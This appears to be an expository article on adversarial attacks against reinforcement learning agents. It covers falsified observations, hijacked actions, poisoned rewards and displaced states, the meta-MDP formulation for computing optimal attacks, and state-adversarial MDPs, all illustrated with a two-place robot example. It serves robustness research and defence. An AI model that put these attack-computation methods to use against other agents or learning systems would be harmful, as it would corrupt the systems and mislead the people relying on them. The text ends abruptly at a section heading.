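# Adversarial changes to observations, actions and rewards in Markov decision processes

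## What can an attacker change between an agent and its environment?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, each of which brings some immediate reward and affects the situation the agent faces next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, is based on this model. The agent might be a warehouse robot, a program that plays video games or a chatbot that adjusts to its users' reactions. In each case, the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. An attacker who can tamper with the observation, action or reward can change what the agent does or learns to do.

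The agent under attack is called the victim. The attacker is a third party that alters what passes between the victim and its environment, and each point where the attacker can do this is called an attack surface.

### The Markov decision process

An MDP has five parts. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the numerical reward the agent receives for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

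A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy has one action for each state; a stochastic one has a probability π(a | s) for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy for ever:

V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value Q_π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. Nobody has to add up the infinite series, because the value of a state equals the reward of the first step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. That relation is the Bellman equation:

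V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′) ]

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, start from this version, which in the present notation reads:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

An agent that knows Q∗ acts optimally by taking the action with the largest Q∗ value in each state. It doesn't need to randomize or remember the past. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) cites a theorem from Puterman's 1994 textbook that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same at every step.

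### A robot with two places

A small robot problem can put numbers on this. The robot is either at a bench or in a corridor. Its two actions are "stay", which keeps it where it is, and "move", which always takes it to the other place. Staying at the bench earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

One policy is to stay at the bench and to move there from the corridor. At the bench, the robot receives a reward of 1 and stays there, so V(bench) = 1 + 0.9 × V(bench), which gives V(bench) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving from the corridor earns no reward, and the bench's value is discounted by one step, so V(corridor) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

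No policy does better, because deviating from this one for a single step lowers the value in either state. Leaving the bench once and then following the policy again is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 10 for staying. Waiting in the corridor for one step is also worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 9 for moving. The optimal values are therefore 10 at the bench and 9 in the corridor. Leaving the bench loses more value than waiting in the corridor, 1.9 compared with 0.9, because the robot misses one reward when it leaves and another while it walks back. A robot that moves at every step alternates between the two places and earns no reward.

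So far the robot has known where it is, but agents often don't know their state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers that case by adding a set of observations and, for each state s, a probability distribution O(s) from which the agent's observation is drawn. The policy then chooses actions based on observations, π(a | o). An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state, as Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the robot has a position sensor that gives the wrong location one time in ten. A careful agent would then keep a belief state, a running estimate of where it probably is, based on its past observations and actions. Much of the theory of attacks assumes a simpler victim that acts only on its latest observation, as the robot does.

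A POMDP can model a faulty sensor, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, argue that it cannot describe an attack, because its observation probabilities cannot express a worst case. Once an attacker has chosen a rule for falsifying observations, that rule is formally an observation distribution like any other. But the attacker would choose a different rule if the victim changed its policy π, and a POMDP cannot represent that dependence.

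### Four exchanges in one time step

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four "subtimes", one for each piece of information exchanged. The environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the environment receives the victim's action, and then the victim receives its reward. At each subtime, an attacker can intercept the true value and replace it. A dagger marks the substitute, so o† replaces the observation o.

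| Exchange | Without an attacker | With an attacker | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The environment enters s | True-state attack: it enters s† | Someone carries the robot from the bench into the corridor |
| Observation | The victim receives o | Observation attack: it receives o† | The sensor reads "corridor" while the robot is at the bench |
| Action | The environment carries out a | Action attack: it carries out a† | The robot chooses "stay" and the motors drive it away |
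| Reward | The victim receives r | Reward attack: it receives r† | The robot stays at the bench and receives 0 instead of 1 |

The attacker may control one or more of these surfaces, but its changes are usually restricted. The feasible set B(x) contains the values it may substitute for the true value x, and a budget is a numerical limit on its changes.

An observation attack affects the environment only through the victim's choice of action, because the victim now draws its action from π(· | o†). If the policy prescribes the same action for the false observation as for the true one, the attack has no effect. An action attack bypasses the policy, because the environment computes the reward and the next state from a† regardless of what the victim chose. A reward attack occurs after the environment has computed the reward and the next state, so it doesn't change the current action or transition.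 It can affect later behaviour only if the victim learns from the rewards it receives.

A false "corridor" reading and a hijacked motor both make the robot leave the bench and earn 0, but the robot's records of the two attacks differ. After the observation attack, the robot has recorded that it saw the corridor, moved and earned nothing, just as it would have after a true corridor reading. After the action attack, it has recorded that it saw the bench, chose to stay and earned nothing, which never happens in this environment without an attack. A victim that keeps such records and knows the environment's rules could notice the action attack at once.

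In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) draw the agent-environment loop with three attack points, leaving out the true state. A survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) classifies attacks by the part of the MDP they affect, using the example of a self-driving car that should go straight. An action attack makes the car turn right, and a reward attack changes a reward of +1 to −1. In the environmental attack, another car appears ahead on the right. The survey is unclear about whether this car is real or a phantom on the sensors, which would be different attacks. The text describes falsely inserting a car into the environment, while the caption describes changing the agent's perception.

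### False reports and changed states

The robot example shows why the difference between an observation attack and a true-state attack matters. Suppose the robot is at the bench and the attacker strikes only once. In the observation attack, the sensor falsely reads "corridor", so the robot moves, earns 0 and ends up in the corridor. In the true-state attack, the robot is put in the corridor before it looks. The sensor correctly reads "corridor", so the robot moves, earns 0 and ends up back at the bench. The robot gets the same reading, takes the same action and receives the same reward in both attacks, but ends up in different places. From the moment of the attack, its discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 with the false reading and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the displacement. The displacement does less harm because the robot's response suits its actual location.

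Most papers nevertheless use "state" to mean the report the victim receives. In their paper on state observations, Zhang and colleagues call their model a "state-adversarial MDP", but the environment still evolves from the true state s while the victim sees a substitute. Their example is a car that drives into a wall because it plans its route from an incorrect GPS position. McMahan and colleagues use the clearer term "perceived-state attack" for an observation attack in a fully observable environment. When other papers use "state perturbation", the reader has to check whether the environment's next state depends on the true state or the altered one.

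Surveys add to the confusion by using "state" as a broad category. Ilahi and colleagues use it to cover altered observations, environments and training data, as well as tampered sensors. Their summary table classifies 21 of 28 papers as attacks on the state, and three each as attacks on actions, rewards and the victim's model (two papers count twice). The 21 include small changes to the pixels of a video game, obstacles added to a path-finding agent's map, and a hostile player who cannot alter the victim's observations directly and has to influence them by how it behaves in the shared world. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that most attacks perturb the state space, but its category is similarly broad, so neither survey gives a separate count of attacks on observations.

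An attacker can also change the dynamics P, the rule by which states follow one another, and the victim may still see every state correctly. Suppose a loose wheel makes the robot's "move" fail half the time. The bench is still worth 10, but the corridor's value now satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V), so it falls from 9 to about 8.2. Robust MDPs, an older line of theory, handle such changes by planning for the worst P in a given set. They suit uncertainty about physical quantities such as a robot's mass.

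In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who changes the transition probabilities P. They give inventory management as a natural case, since market supply and demand drive the transitions there. Attacks on the true state can have the same effect. An attacker who displaces the robot by the same rule after every transition has in effect given the environment new transition probabilities. The two kinds of attack differ when the attacker chooses when to intervene.

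### Fixed policies and learning policies

The same alteration can have different effects depending on whether the victim is still learning. A test-time attack targets a victim whose policy π is fixed, so it can make the victim act badly but cannot change π. A training-time attack, or poisoning, targets a victim that updates π from what it receives. The attacker usually wants to cause a lasting change in π, often toward a particular target policy π†.

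Q-learning, the method that Zhang and colleagues attack in their reward-poisoning work, shows the mechanism. The victim keeps a table of estimated action values and after each step corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where η is the learning rate. Start the robot at the bench with a table full of zeros and η = 0.5, and let it try "stay". An honest reward of 1 raises that entry to 0.5, and the robot will prefer to stay. If the attacker delivers −1 instead, the entry falls to −0.5, below the untouched 0 for "move", and at its next greedy choice the robot leaves the bench. One false number has changed its behaviour. The same −1 sent to a robot with a fixed policy changes nothing it does.

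An agent that keeps learning after it goes into use is still open to training-time attacks. Majadas and colleagues let agents learn routes to goals in 20-by-20 grids for 1,000 episodes, long enough to find a working policy, and then began flipping the sign of the reward at the goal while the agents were still updating. When the attacker flipped rewards with a probability above 0.4, all the learned policies went wrong. In a test-time experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Ilahi and colleagues describe, tampered sensor data sent a navigating robot down false routes, and the robot returned to the correct route by itself once the tampering stopped. Such an attack leaves little evidence, but it has to continue for as long as the attacker wants the effect.

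Some training-time attacks target a victim that doesn't learn from experience. One victim that Rakhsha and colleagues study receives a full description of the MDP and computes its policy by planning. The attacker corrupts the description beforehand, so the policy the victim computes is optimal for the corrupted MDP rather than the real one.

### Three separate lines of work

Research on the three main attack surfaces (observations, actions and rewards) began in different fields. Observation attacks came from image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied such adversarial examples to agents trained to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half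 or more. Work on actions drew on robust control. Tessler and colleagues considered a robot that is pushed or is heavier than its designers assumed, and modelled the disturbance as an adversary with partial control over the action. Reward poisoning grew from work on corrupted training data and on bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Around 2020, Zhang and colleagues, who studied poisoned rewards, and Rakhsha and colleagues, who studied poisoned environments, applied it to victims facing problems with many states. In 2021, Majadas and colleagues still complained that reward attacks had received very little attention. McMahan and colleagues then brought all the surfaces together in a meta-MDP, the decision process that the attacker faces, but specialised work has continued. For instance, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies reward poisoning in linear MDPs, where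 rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

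## How can all the attacks be written as one decision problem?

An attacker also makes decisions in sequence. At each exchange it sees the true value and chooses a replacement, which affects what it faces at the next exchange. McMahan and colleagues formulate this as a separate MDP, the meta-MDP, in which the attacker is the agent and the victim and original environment together form the attacker's environment. Any method that finds the best policy for an ordinary MDP can then find the best attack, whichever surfaces the attacker controls. They report that provably optimal attacks previously existed only for false observations shown to a victim that had stopped learning.

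### The attacker's choices and its reward

The original environment may have a noisy sensor, so McMahan and colleagues describe it as a POMDP. The victim follows a fixed policy π that depends only on the latest observation. When all four surfaces are open, the attacker replaces the state, then the observation, then the action and then the reward, one at each subtime. Each substitute affects what happens next, so one alteration can make another necessary. If the attacker moves the robot into the corridor at the first subtime, an unaltered sensor will report the corridor, and the attacker must then decide whether to falsify that report too.

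The feasible sets limit each substitution. In the simplest version, they depend only on the value that the attacker replaces. In the general version, they depend on everything that has happened so far in the time step, so the set is B(s) at the first subtime, then B(s, o), B(s, o, a) and B(s, o, a, r). Suppose a camera watches the bench, so the attacker will override the robot's motors only in the corridor. Then B(corridor, o, a) contains both "stay" and "move", while B(bench, o, a) contains only a, the action the robot chose.

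The attacker's aim takes the form of a second reward function, g(s, a, r). An attacker who wants to do damage has g = −r and gains whatever the victim loses. An attacker with a target policy π† has g = 1 when the action matches π†(s) and g = 0 when it doesn't, so its total counts the matching steps, with later ones discounted. Either way, the attacker looks for the policy ν that maximises

E[ g(s₀, a₀, r₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁, r₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂, r₂) + … ]

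Other choices of g are possible. *RAT* (2024), which covers only false observations, bases the attacker's reward on human preferences about how the victim should behave. Finding the best attacker again means solving an MDP.

### Why the attacker needs more than the state

The state of an MDP has to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Halfway through a time step, neither the environment's state nor the latest message is enough on its own. Suppose the attacker intercepts the command "move" on its way to the robot's motors. The command takes the robot to the bench if it is in the corridor, but away from the bench if it is already there. The robot might give the command at the bench after a false reading, so the attacker has to remember where the robot is to judge whether to let the command through.

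The meta-state therefore records what has happened since the time step began, and it gains an entry at each subtime.

| Subtime | Meta-state | The attacker chooses | Random draw | Next meta-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s† from B(s) | The environment draws o, given s† | (s†, o) |
| 2 | (s, o) | o† from B(s, o) | The victim draws a, given o† | (s, o†, a) |
| 3 | (s, o, a) | a† from B(s, o, a) | The environment draws r, given s and a† | (s, o, a†, r) |
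| 4 | (s, o, a, r) | r† from B(s, o, a, r) | The environment draws s′, given s and a | s′ |

In each row, the probabilities for the next meta-state depend only on the current meta-state and the attacker's choice, which is the Markov property. The victim's policy supplies the probabilities in the second row and the environment supplies them in the others, so the attacker can treat a victim with a fixed policy as one more random mechanism. After the fourth subtime, the attacker can discard the record because the next state depends only on s and a, and the victim has no memory.

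The observation stays in the record after the victim has acted on it because the feasible sets may depend on it, although the reward and the next state do not. McMahan and colleagues remark that keeping this record adds little burden, since the attacker would need it anyway to know which substitutions it may make. But the limits can refer back only as far as the start of the current time step, so a rule such as "no more than five false readings in total" would need a counter in the meta-state.

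The attacker receives g at the fourth subtime and nothing at the first three. Four steps of the meta-MDP make up one step of the original problem, so each subtime needs a weaker discount. McMahan and colleagues set the discount factor to γ^(1/4), so that four steps together discount by γ. For the robot, with γ = 0.9, the factor is about 0.974. If the attacker applied 0.9 at every subtime, a reward one full time step away would keep only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its value. The attacker would then favour quick damage over greater damage later more strongly than the original problem warrants.

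Even with the slower discount, the two totals don't match exactly. The first reward in the meta-MDP comes three subtimes after the start, so every reward there is multiplied by an extra γ^(3/4), about 0.924 for the robot. This factor is the same for all attacks, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

The function g scores a†, the action that the environment carried out, because that is the action in the record by the fourth subtime. McMahan and colleagues describe the target-policy attacker as wanting the victim to *choose* matching actions, but under their formula an attacker who can replace the victim's action scores a point for every matching action it forces, whatever the victim chose. Scoring the victim's own choices would require a record of both the chosen action and a†.

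Rewards raise a similar problem, because g takes the substitute reward r† as input. Suppose an attacker can alter only rewards and has g = −r. Its best attack is to deliver the lowest feasible reward at every step. The robot's policy is fixed, so it stays at the bench as before and receives 0 each time. The attack maximizes the attacker's objective without harming the robot's work.

### Closing some of the surfaces

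Few attackers control all four surfaces. Leaving a single value in a surface's feasible set closes that surface. For example, if B(s, o, a) = {a}, the attacker can only pass on the victim's action. There are 15 combinations with at least one surface open, and all are special cases of the same meta-MDP.

If only observations are open and the victim normally sees the true state, the four subtimes collapse into one transition:

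P̃(s′ | s, o†) = Σₐ π(a | o†) P(s′ | s, a)

Zhang and colleagues formulated this attacker's MDP in their 2020 work on state observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), by four of the same researchers, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the attacker. The attacker may pick any false state, but picking one outside the feasible set brings a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never does so. In the paper's examples, an earlier attack made the victim stop, which still left it with a small positive reward, while the trained attacker made it move away from its goal and receive a large negative reward.

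### One step of the robot's meta-MDP

The robot problem has two places, two possible sensor readings, two actions and two reward values. That makes 2 meta-states at the first subtime, 4 at the second, 8 at the third and 16 at the fourth, or 30 in all. McMahan and colleagues give |S||O||A||R| as an upper bound, which would be 16. That product counts only the meta-states at the fourth subtime, but the full sum is never more than four times as large, so their conclusions about size still hold. Many of the 30 never occur. For instance, the robot's sensor is accurate until the attacker interferes, so at the second subtime the robot is never at the bench with an unaltered reading of "corridor".

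Suppose the attacker controls only the observations and wants to do damage. The robot is at the bench, and the attacker falsifies one reading.

| Subtime | Meta-state | The attacker's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bench | None | The sensor reads "bench" |
| 2 | (bench, "bench") | Substitutes "corridor" | The robot chooses "move" |
| 3 | (bench, "corridor", move) | None | The environment produces a reward of 0 |
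| 4 | (bench, "corridor", move, 0) | None; it collects g = 0 | The robot arrives in the corridor |

With a correct reading, the fourth meta-state would have been (bench, "bench", stay, 1). The attacker would have received −1, and the robot would still be at the bench.

To compare the two choices, the attacker also has to look ahead. If it never interferes after this choice, a false reading gives the robot a total of 8.1, as calculated earlier, and the attacker −8.1. Leaving the reading alone gives the attacker −10, so the false reading is the better choice. (The meta-MDP's own values are 0.924 times these, about −7.48 and −9.24.)

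Policy iteration, a standard planning method, makes the same comparison in every meta-state. It evaluates a policy, changes each choice that a single deviation would improve, and repeats. Suppose it starts with an attacker that never interferes. A false reading at the bench improves the attacker's total, as calculated above. So does a false "bench" reading in the corridor, which makes the robot wait and raises the total from −9 to −8.1. The new policy therefore falsifies both readings. The robot then leaves the bench, waits in the corridor forever and receives no reward. The attacker's total is now 0, which no attack can improve on because the robot's rewards are never negative, so policy iteration has found an optimal attack after one round of changes.

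This problem doesn't need all 30 meta-states. The paper's appendix gives a simpler version for cases where the victim's policy and the environment's rewards are deterministic and the victim sees the true state. It uses only the original states, of which the robot has two. In this version, the attacker can change the observation, the state, the action or the reward, but only one of them per time step.

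### How hard it is to find the best attack

By Proposition 1, the largest expected reward that any attack on π can achieve equals the optimal value of the meta-MDP, up to the constant factor. Any optimal policy for the meta-MDP that is deterministic and stationary, meaning the same at every step, is also an optimal attack, so an attacker gains nothing by randomizing or by remembering earlier time steps. The proposition follows directly from Puterman's theorem on optimal policies, which applies because the meta-MDP is an MDP. A defender can also use the optimal value, with g = −r, to find how little reward the victim can expect under the worst feasible attack on its current policy, but choosing a better policy is a separate and harder problem.

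By Proposition 2, the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the size of the original problem if either the environment produces only finitely many reward values or the attacker can't alter rewards. An attacker who knows the environment and π can then compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who knows neither can learn it from a polynomial number of interactions. The counting argument needs this condition because the fourth group of meta-states has a separate entry for each reward value, so the group would be infinite if a reward could be any number between 0 and 1. An attacker who can't alter rewards makes no choice that depends on r and can leave it out of the record.

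To learn an attack, the attacker sits between the victim and the environment, makes substitutions and treats what follows as its own experience. It can use any off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm and needs to store only the current s, o, a and r, but it must see all four. If the robot's sensor were noisy, an attacker that had tapped only the sensor cable wouldn't know where the robot was and would face a POMDP, which is much harder to solve.

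The polynomial bound is also weaker than it sounds, because it is polynomial in the size of a table listing every state and observation. For a victim that plays a video game from the screen, every possible image is an observation, and the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. McMahan and colleagues treat a team of victims as a single victim that chooses joint actions, and their results carry over unchanged. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of victims. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, almost ten million.

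*SAJA* (2025), which attacks the observations and actions of several agents at once, therefore treats the optimal attack as intractable and looks only one step ahead. At each time step, the attacker changes the observation, then changes the resulting action to further lower the critic's value, a learned estimate of long-term reward. If that estimate is accurate enough, the gap between this attack and the optimal one is bounded. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which does not limit the size of the table.

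Theorem 1 offers a way round the table when the problem is linear. In a linear MDP, a list of d features φ(s, a) describes each pair of state and action, and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features:

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩

where μ(s′) holds the weights for the next state s′ and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". A linear policy has the same form, π(a | o) = ⟨ψ(o), δ(a)⟩. If both the environment M and the policy π are linear, so is the meta-MDP, and its dimension is at most max{d(π), d(M)} + 1. The extra dimension holds the attacker's reward. Algorithms for linear MDPs can then compute or learn the optimal attack efficiently, even when there are too many states to list.

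The theorem depends on the division into subtimes. The one-step formula for P̃ above multiplies π by P, and the product of two linear expressions is quadratic. In the meta-MDP, each transition involves only one draw, by the victim or by the environment, so this product never appears. Requiring a linear policy is still a strong restriction. A victim that takes the action with the highest estimated Q value generally doesn't have a linear policy, even if its estimates are linear, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation. Neural network policies generally aren't linear either.

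### Two other ways to write the attacks

Other researchers have wanted a common notation for different reasons. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing how agents cope with disturbances. Their Disrupted-MDP adds three functions, called disruptors, to an MDP that runs for T steps:

(S, A, T, P, r, D_s, D_r, D_a)

D_s maps the true state to the state the agent sees, D_r does the same for the reward, and D_a maps the chosen action to the one the environment carries out. An environment-disruptor replaces the nominal transition probabilities and reward function, P⁰ and r⁰, with the P and r in the tuple. *OmniPiano* (2026), which applies the scheme to simulated piano playing, gives the environment-disruptor its own symbol, D_e. When all four disruptors leave their inputs unchanged, the problem reduces to the ordinary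 MDP, much as it does when every feasible set in the meta-MDP contains only the true value.

The scheme separates a real change in the reward function from a false report of the reward, which the meta-MDP doesn't do. The distinction affects the victim's score. Gu and colleagues add up the rewards that the disturbed environment produces, before D_r alters them, whereas *OmniPiano* adds up the altered rewards. Under a reward attack, a pianist with a fixed policy could play the same notes and keep its score by the first measure but lose points by the second.

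Gu and colleagues use the term "disruptor" for attackers, but also for random noise, a changed robot body and outside disturbances such as wind. They describe the adversarial setting as a zero-sum game in which any algorithm can be the adversary, but they write down only the agent's optimisation problem. In one experiment, the adversary was a large language model that received a description of the task, with the current state and reward, and returned a false state. The agent, a simulated walking robot trained with a standard algorithm, did worse under this attack than under uniform random noise. Random noise is a weak baseline, though, and the result doesn't show how close the language model came to the best attack.

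The disruptors, as defined, are also less flexible than the attacker's policy ν. D_a(a) takes only the action as input, so it can't block the robot's "move" in the corridor but allow it at the bench. An attacker using ν(s, o, a) can do this because ν also takes the state and observation as inputs.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) start from the parts of the model instead of the exchanges. They write the environment as a POMDP Ω = (S, A, T, R, X, O), where T is now the transition function, X the set of observations and O the rule that produces them. A map φ, with one component for each part of Ω, turns Ω into an altered environment φ(Ω). Their survey concentrates on φ_O and φ_T, treats changes to the sets S, A and X as a separate problem, and leaves out φ_R on the ground that an agent uses the reward function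 only during training.

In this scheme, an action attack is a change to the transition function because, from the victim's point of view, its actions no longer lead where they used to. True-state attacks are also treated as changes to the transition function, and the survey is more precise about their timing than the other two notations. An attacker can move the victim after a transition, early enough for the victim to observe its new state before acting, or after the victim has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. McMahan and colleagues mention both possibilities and, for simplicity, work with the first.

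In the robot example, the total depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker moves the robot from the bench before it looks, its discounted total is still 9. If the attacker waits until the robot has chosen "stay", the robot stays in the corridor and earns 0, which lowers the total to 8.1.

The survey does state an optimisation problem for the attacker, which it calls ξ. It sits inside the problem of training the victim:

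π* = argmax_π E[ R(τ) ] under attack by ξ*, where ξ* = argmin_ξ Δ(ξ)

R(τ) is the discounted reward over a run τ. The defender solves the outer problem and the attacker solves the inner one, minimising an objective Δ that the survey does not specify. Δ can be the victim's expected reward, which corresponds to g = −r. It can also be the negative of how far a false observation shifts the victim's choice of action, so that the attacker maximises the shift. This second objective doesn't fit g(s, a, r), because it compares the victim's responses to the true and the false observation. One could let g depend on the full meta-state and the attacker's latest choice, and the problem would still be an MDP.

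Schott and colleagues also write out the attacker's decision process for each kind of perturbation, treating the victim's policy as part of the transitions. The idea is the same as in the meta-MDP, but the attacker makes one decision per time step, and each kind of perturbation has its own process.

| | Meta-MDP | Disrupted-MDP | Alteration map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Yes | D_s | φ_O |
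| Actions | Yes | D_a | Part of φ_T |
| Rewards | Reported reward | Reported reward (D_r) and reward function | Named as φ_R, then left out |
| True state | Yes | Only through a changed environment | Part of φ_T, with the timing specified |
| Transition rule | Only by displacing the state | Changed environment | φ_T |
| Attacker's optimisation | Maximise the expected discounted sum of g | Described in words | Minimise Δ, whose form is open |
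| Victim | Fixed policy | Fixed or still learning | Fixed in the attacker's problem, trained in the defender's |

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same researchers, states the two-level problem more briefly. It takes the victim's expected reward as Δ and confines the attacker to an uncertainty set whose radius caps the size of its perturbations. The paper also warns that if the set lets the attacker choose a perturbation independently for each state and action, the attacker can become so strong that the task is impossible or that a victim trained against it becomes too cautious. The feasible sets of the meta-MDP allow this independent choice, which makes the attacker's problem easy to solve step by step but may give the attacker more freedom than a real one would have.

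### A victim that does not change

The meta-MDP works only if the victim's policy π(a | o†) stays fixed during the attack. If the victim updates its policy, the probabilities in the second row of the meta-MDP change over time.

McMahan and colleagues relax the restriction for victims with a finite memory. They add the memory to every meta-state, and it stores false observations and rewards in the same way as true ones. A learning algorithm is formally also a rule that turns past experience into actions, but learners are hard to cover this way because the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's response to every possible history. A robot that remembers its last ten steps, each with two possible readings, two actions and two rewards, has 8¹⁰ possible memories, more than a billion.

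In work on poisoned rewards, the attacker therefore has a different task. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, the attacker succeeds if the altered rewards make the target policy optimal in every state the learner can reach, and it is penalized for the total size of its changes over all episodes.

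## What happens when the attacker changes what the agent observes?

If the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker who can only falsify observations can only choose, at each step, among the action distributions that the policy already assigns to observations. The harm depends on which false observations are feasible and how differently the victim acts on them. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) models this case by adding to an ordinary MDP the set B(s) of states that the attacker may report when the true state is s.

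### The worst attacker for a given policy

The SA-MDP assumes that the attacker follows a fixed, deterministic rule based only on the current state. As in the meta-MDP, this costs the attacker nothing. Let Ṽ_π(s) be the value of the policy π under the worst feasible attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over reports:

Ṽ_π(s) = min over s† in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s†) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽ_π(s′) ]

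The false state s† appears only inside the policy. The reward and the next state depend on the true s.

One can solve the equation by starting with any guess V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Theorem 2 guarantees that this works because the operation, written L, is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size.

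The proof compares two guesses, V₁ and V₂, at a state where LV₁ is the larger result. Suppose the attacker uses the report that is worst under V₂ in both calculations. That report may not be the worst one under V₁, so the substitution can only raise the first result and widen the gap. Both calculations now have the same action probabilities and the same rewards. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times an average of V₁ − V₂ over the possible next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest difference. So

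max over s of |(LV₁)(s) − (LV₂)(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |V₁(s) − V₂(s)|

and repeated application converges to the same answer from every starting guess.

Suppose the attacker can report either place to the robot at any time, so that B(bench) and B(corridor) both contain both places. The robot follows the policy that is best without an attack, staying on a "bench" reading and moving on a "corridor" reading. The initial guess is that policy's values without an attack, 10 and 9. One false reading lowers either value to 8.1, as calculated earlier, so the first round gives 8.1 in both places. The next round gives 7.29, and each further round multiplies the values by 0.9, so they approach 0, which matches the result of policy iteration. The values after n rounds are the robot's expected returns if the attacker interferes for n steps and then stops.

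### Why a random policy can do better

The robot has three other deterministic policies. It can reverse its responses, but then the attacker can keep it from earning anything just by reporting the truth. If it always moves, it earns nothing even without an attack. If it always stays, it earns 10 if it starts at the bench and 0 if it starts in the corridor, whatever the attacker reports.

Now let the robot ignore its sensor and stay with probability σ at every step. False readings have no effect on it, so its values satisfy

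V(bench) = σ + 0.9 [ σ V(bench) + (1 − σ) V(corridor) ]

V(corridor) = 0.9 [ σ V(corridor) + (1 − σ) V(bench) ]

Adding the two equations shows that the values sum to 10σ. Subtracting them gives a difference of σ / (1.9 − 1.8σ). With σ = 0.5, the sum is 5 and the difference is 0.5, so the values are 2.75 and 2.25. With σ = 0.81, the sum is 8.1 and the difference is about 1.83.

| Policy | Value from the bench under the worst attack | Value from the corridor under the worst attack |
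|---|---|---|
| Stay on "bench", move on "corridor" | 0 | 0 |
| Move on "bench", stay on "corridor" | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Stay with probability 0.81 | 4.97 | 3.13 |

No deterministic policy earns any reward from the corridor, so none matches the coin-flipping robot in both places. By Theorem 3, some SA-MDPs, like this one, have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy equals or beats in every state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

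Theorem 4 shows that sometimes no stationary policy is best in every state, even if stochastic policies are allowed. In the robot example, the robot can get a value of 10 from the bench only if it always stays, whichever reading it sees. Otherwise the attacker would show it the reading that sometimes makes it leave. But a robot that always stays gets 0 from the corridor, where other policies get more than 3, so no policy is best in both places.

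Zhang and colleagues prove both theorems with their own three-state example, in which acting at random has value 50 in every state and the best deterministic policy has values 0, 100 and 100 in the three states. The transitions and rewards printed in their appendix don't produce these values, because two of the rewards are for transitions with probability zero. The robot example is an independent check of both theorems.

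Theorem 4 is less of an obstacle if the designer knows where the victim will start. For a robot that always starts in the corridor, the best stationary policy is to stay with probability about 0.81. If the robot is equally likely to start in either place, the best policy is to always stay, which gives an average of 5. The designer has to decide which starting states matter. Computing the best policy is also hard in general, as a later section explains.

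Zhang and colleagues also suggest policies that depend on the past, which would help the robot a great deal if its rewards are reliable. It can stay once, whatever the sensor reads. A reward of 1 means it is at the bench, so it keeps staying and earns 10 in total. A reward of 0 means it is in the corridor, so it moves and then stays, earning 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. This policy isn't best from both places, because a robot that moves first and then runs the same test earns 9 from the corridor, though only 7.29 from the bench.

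### How much can a policy lose?

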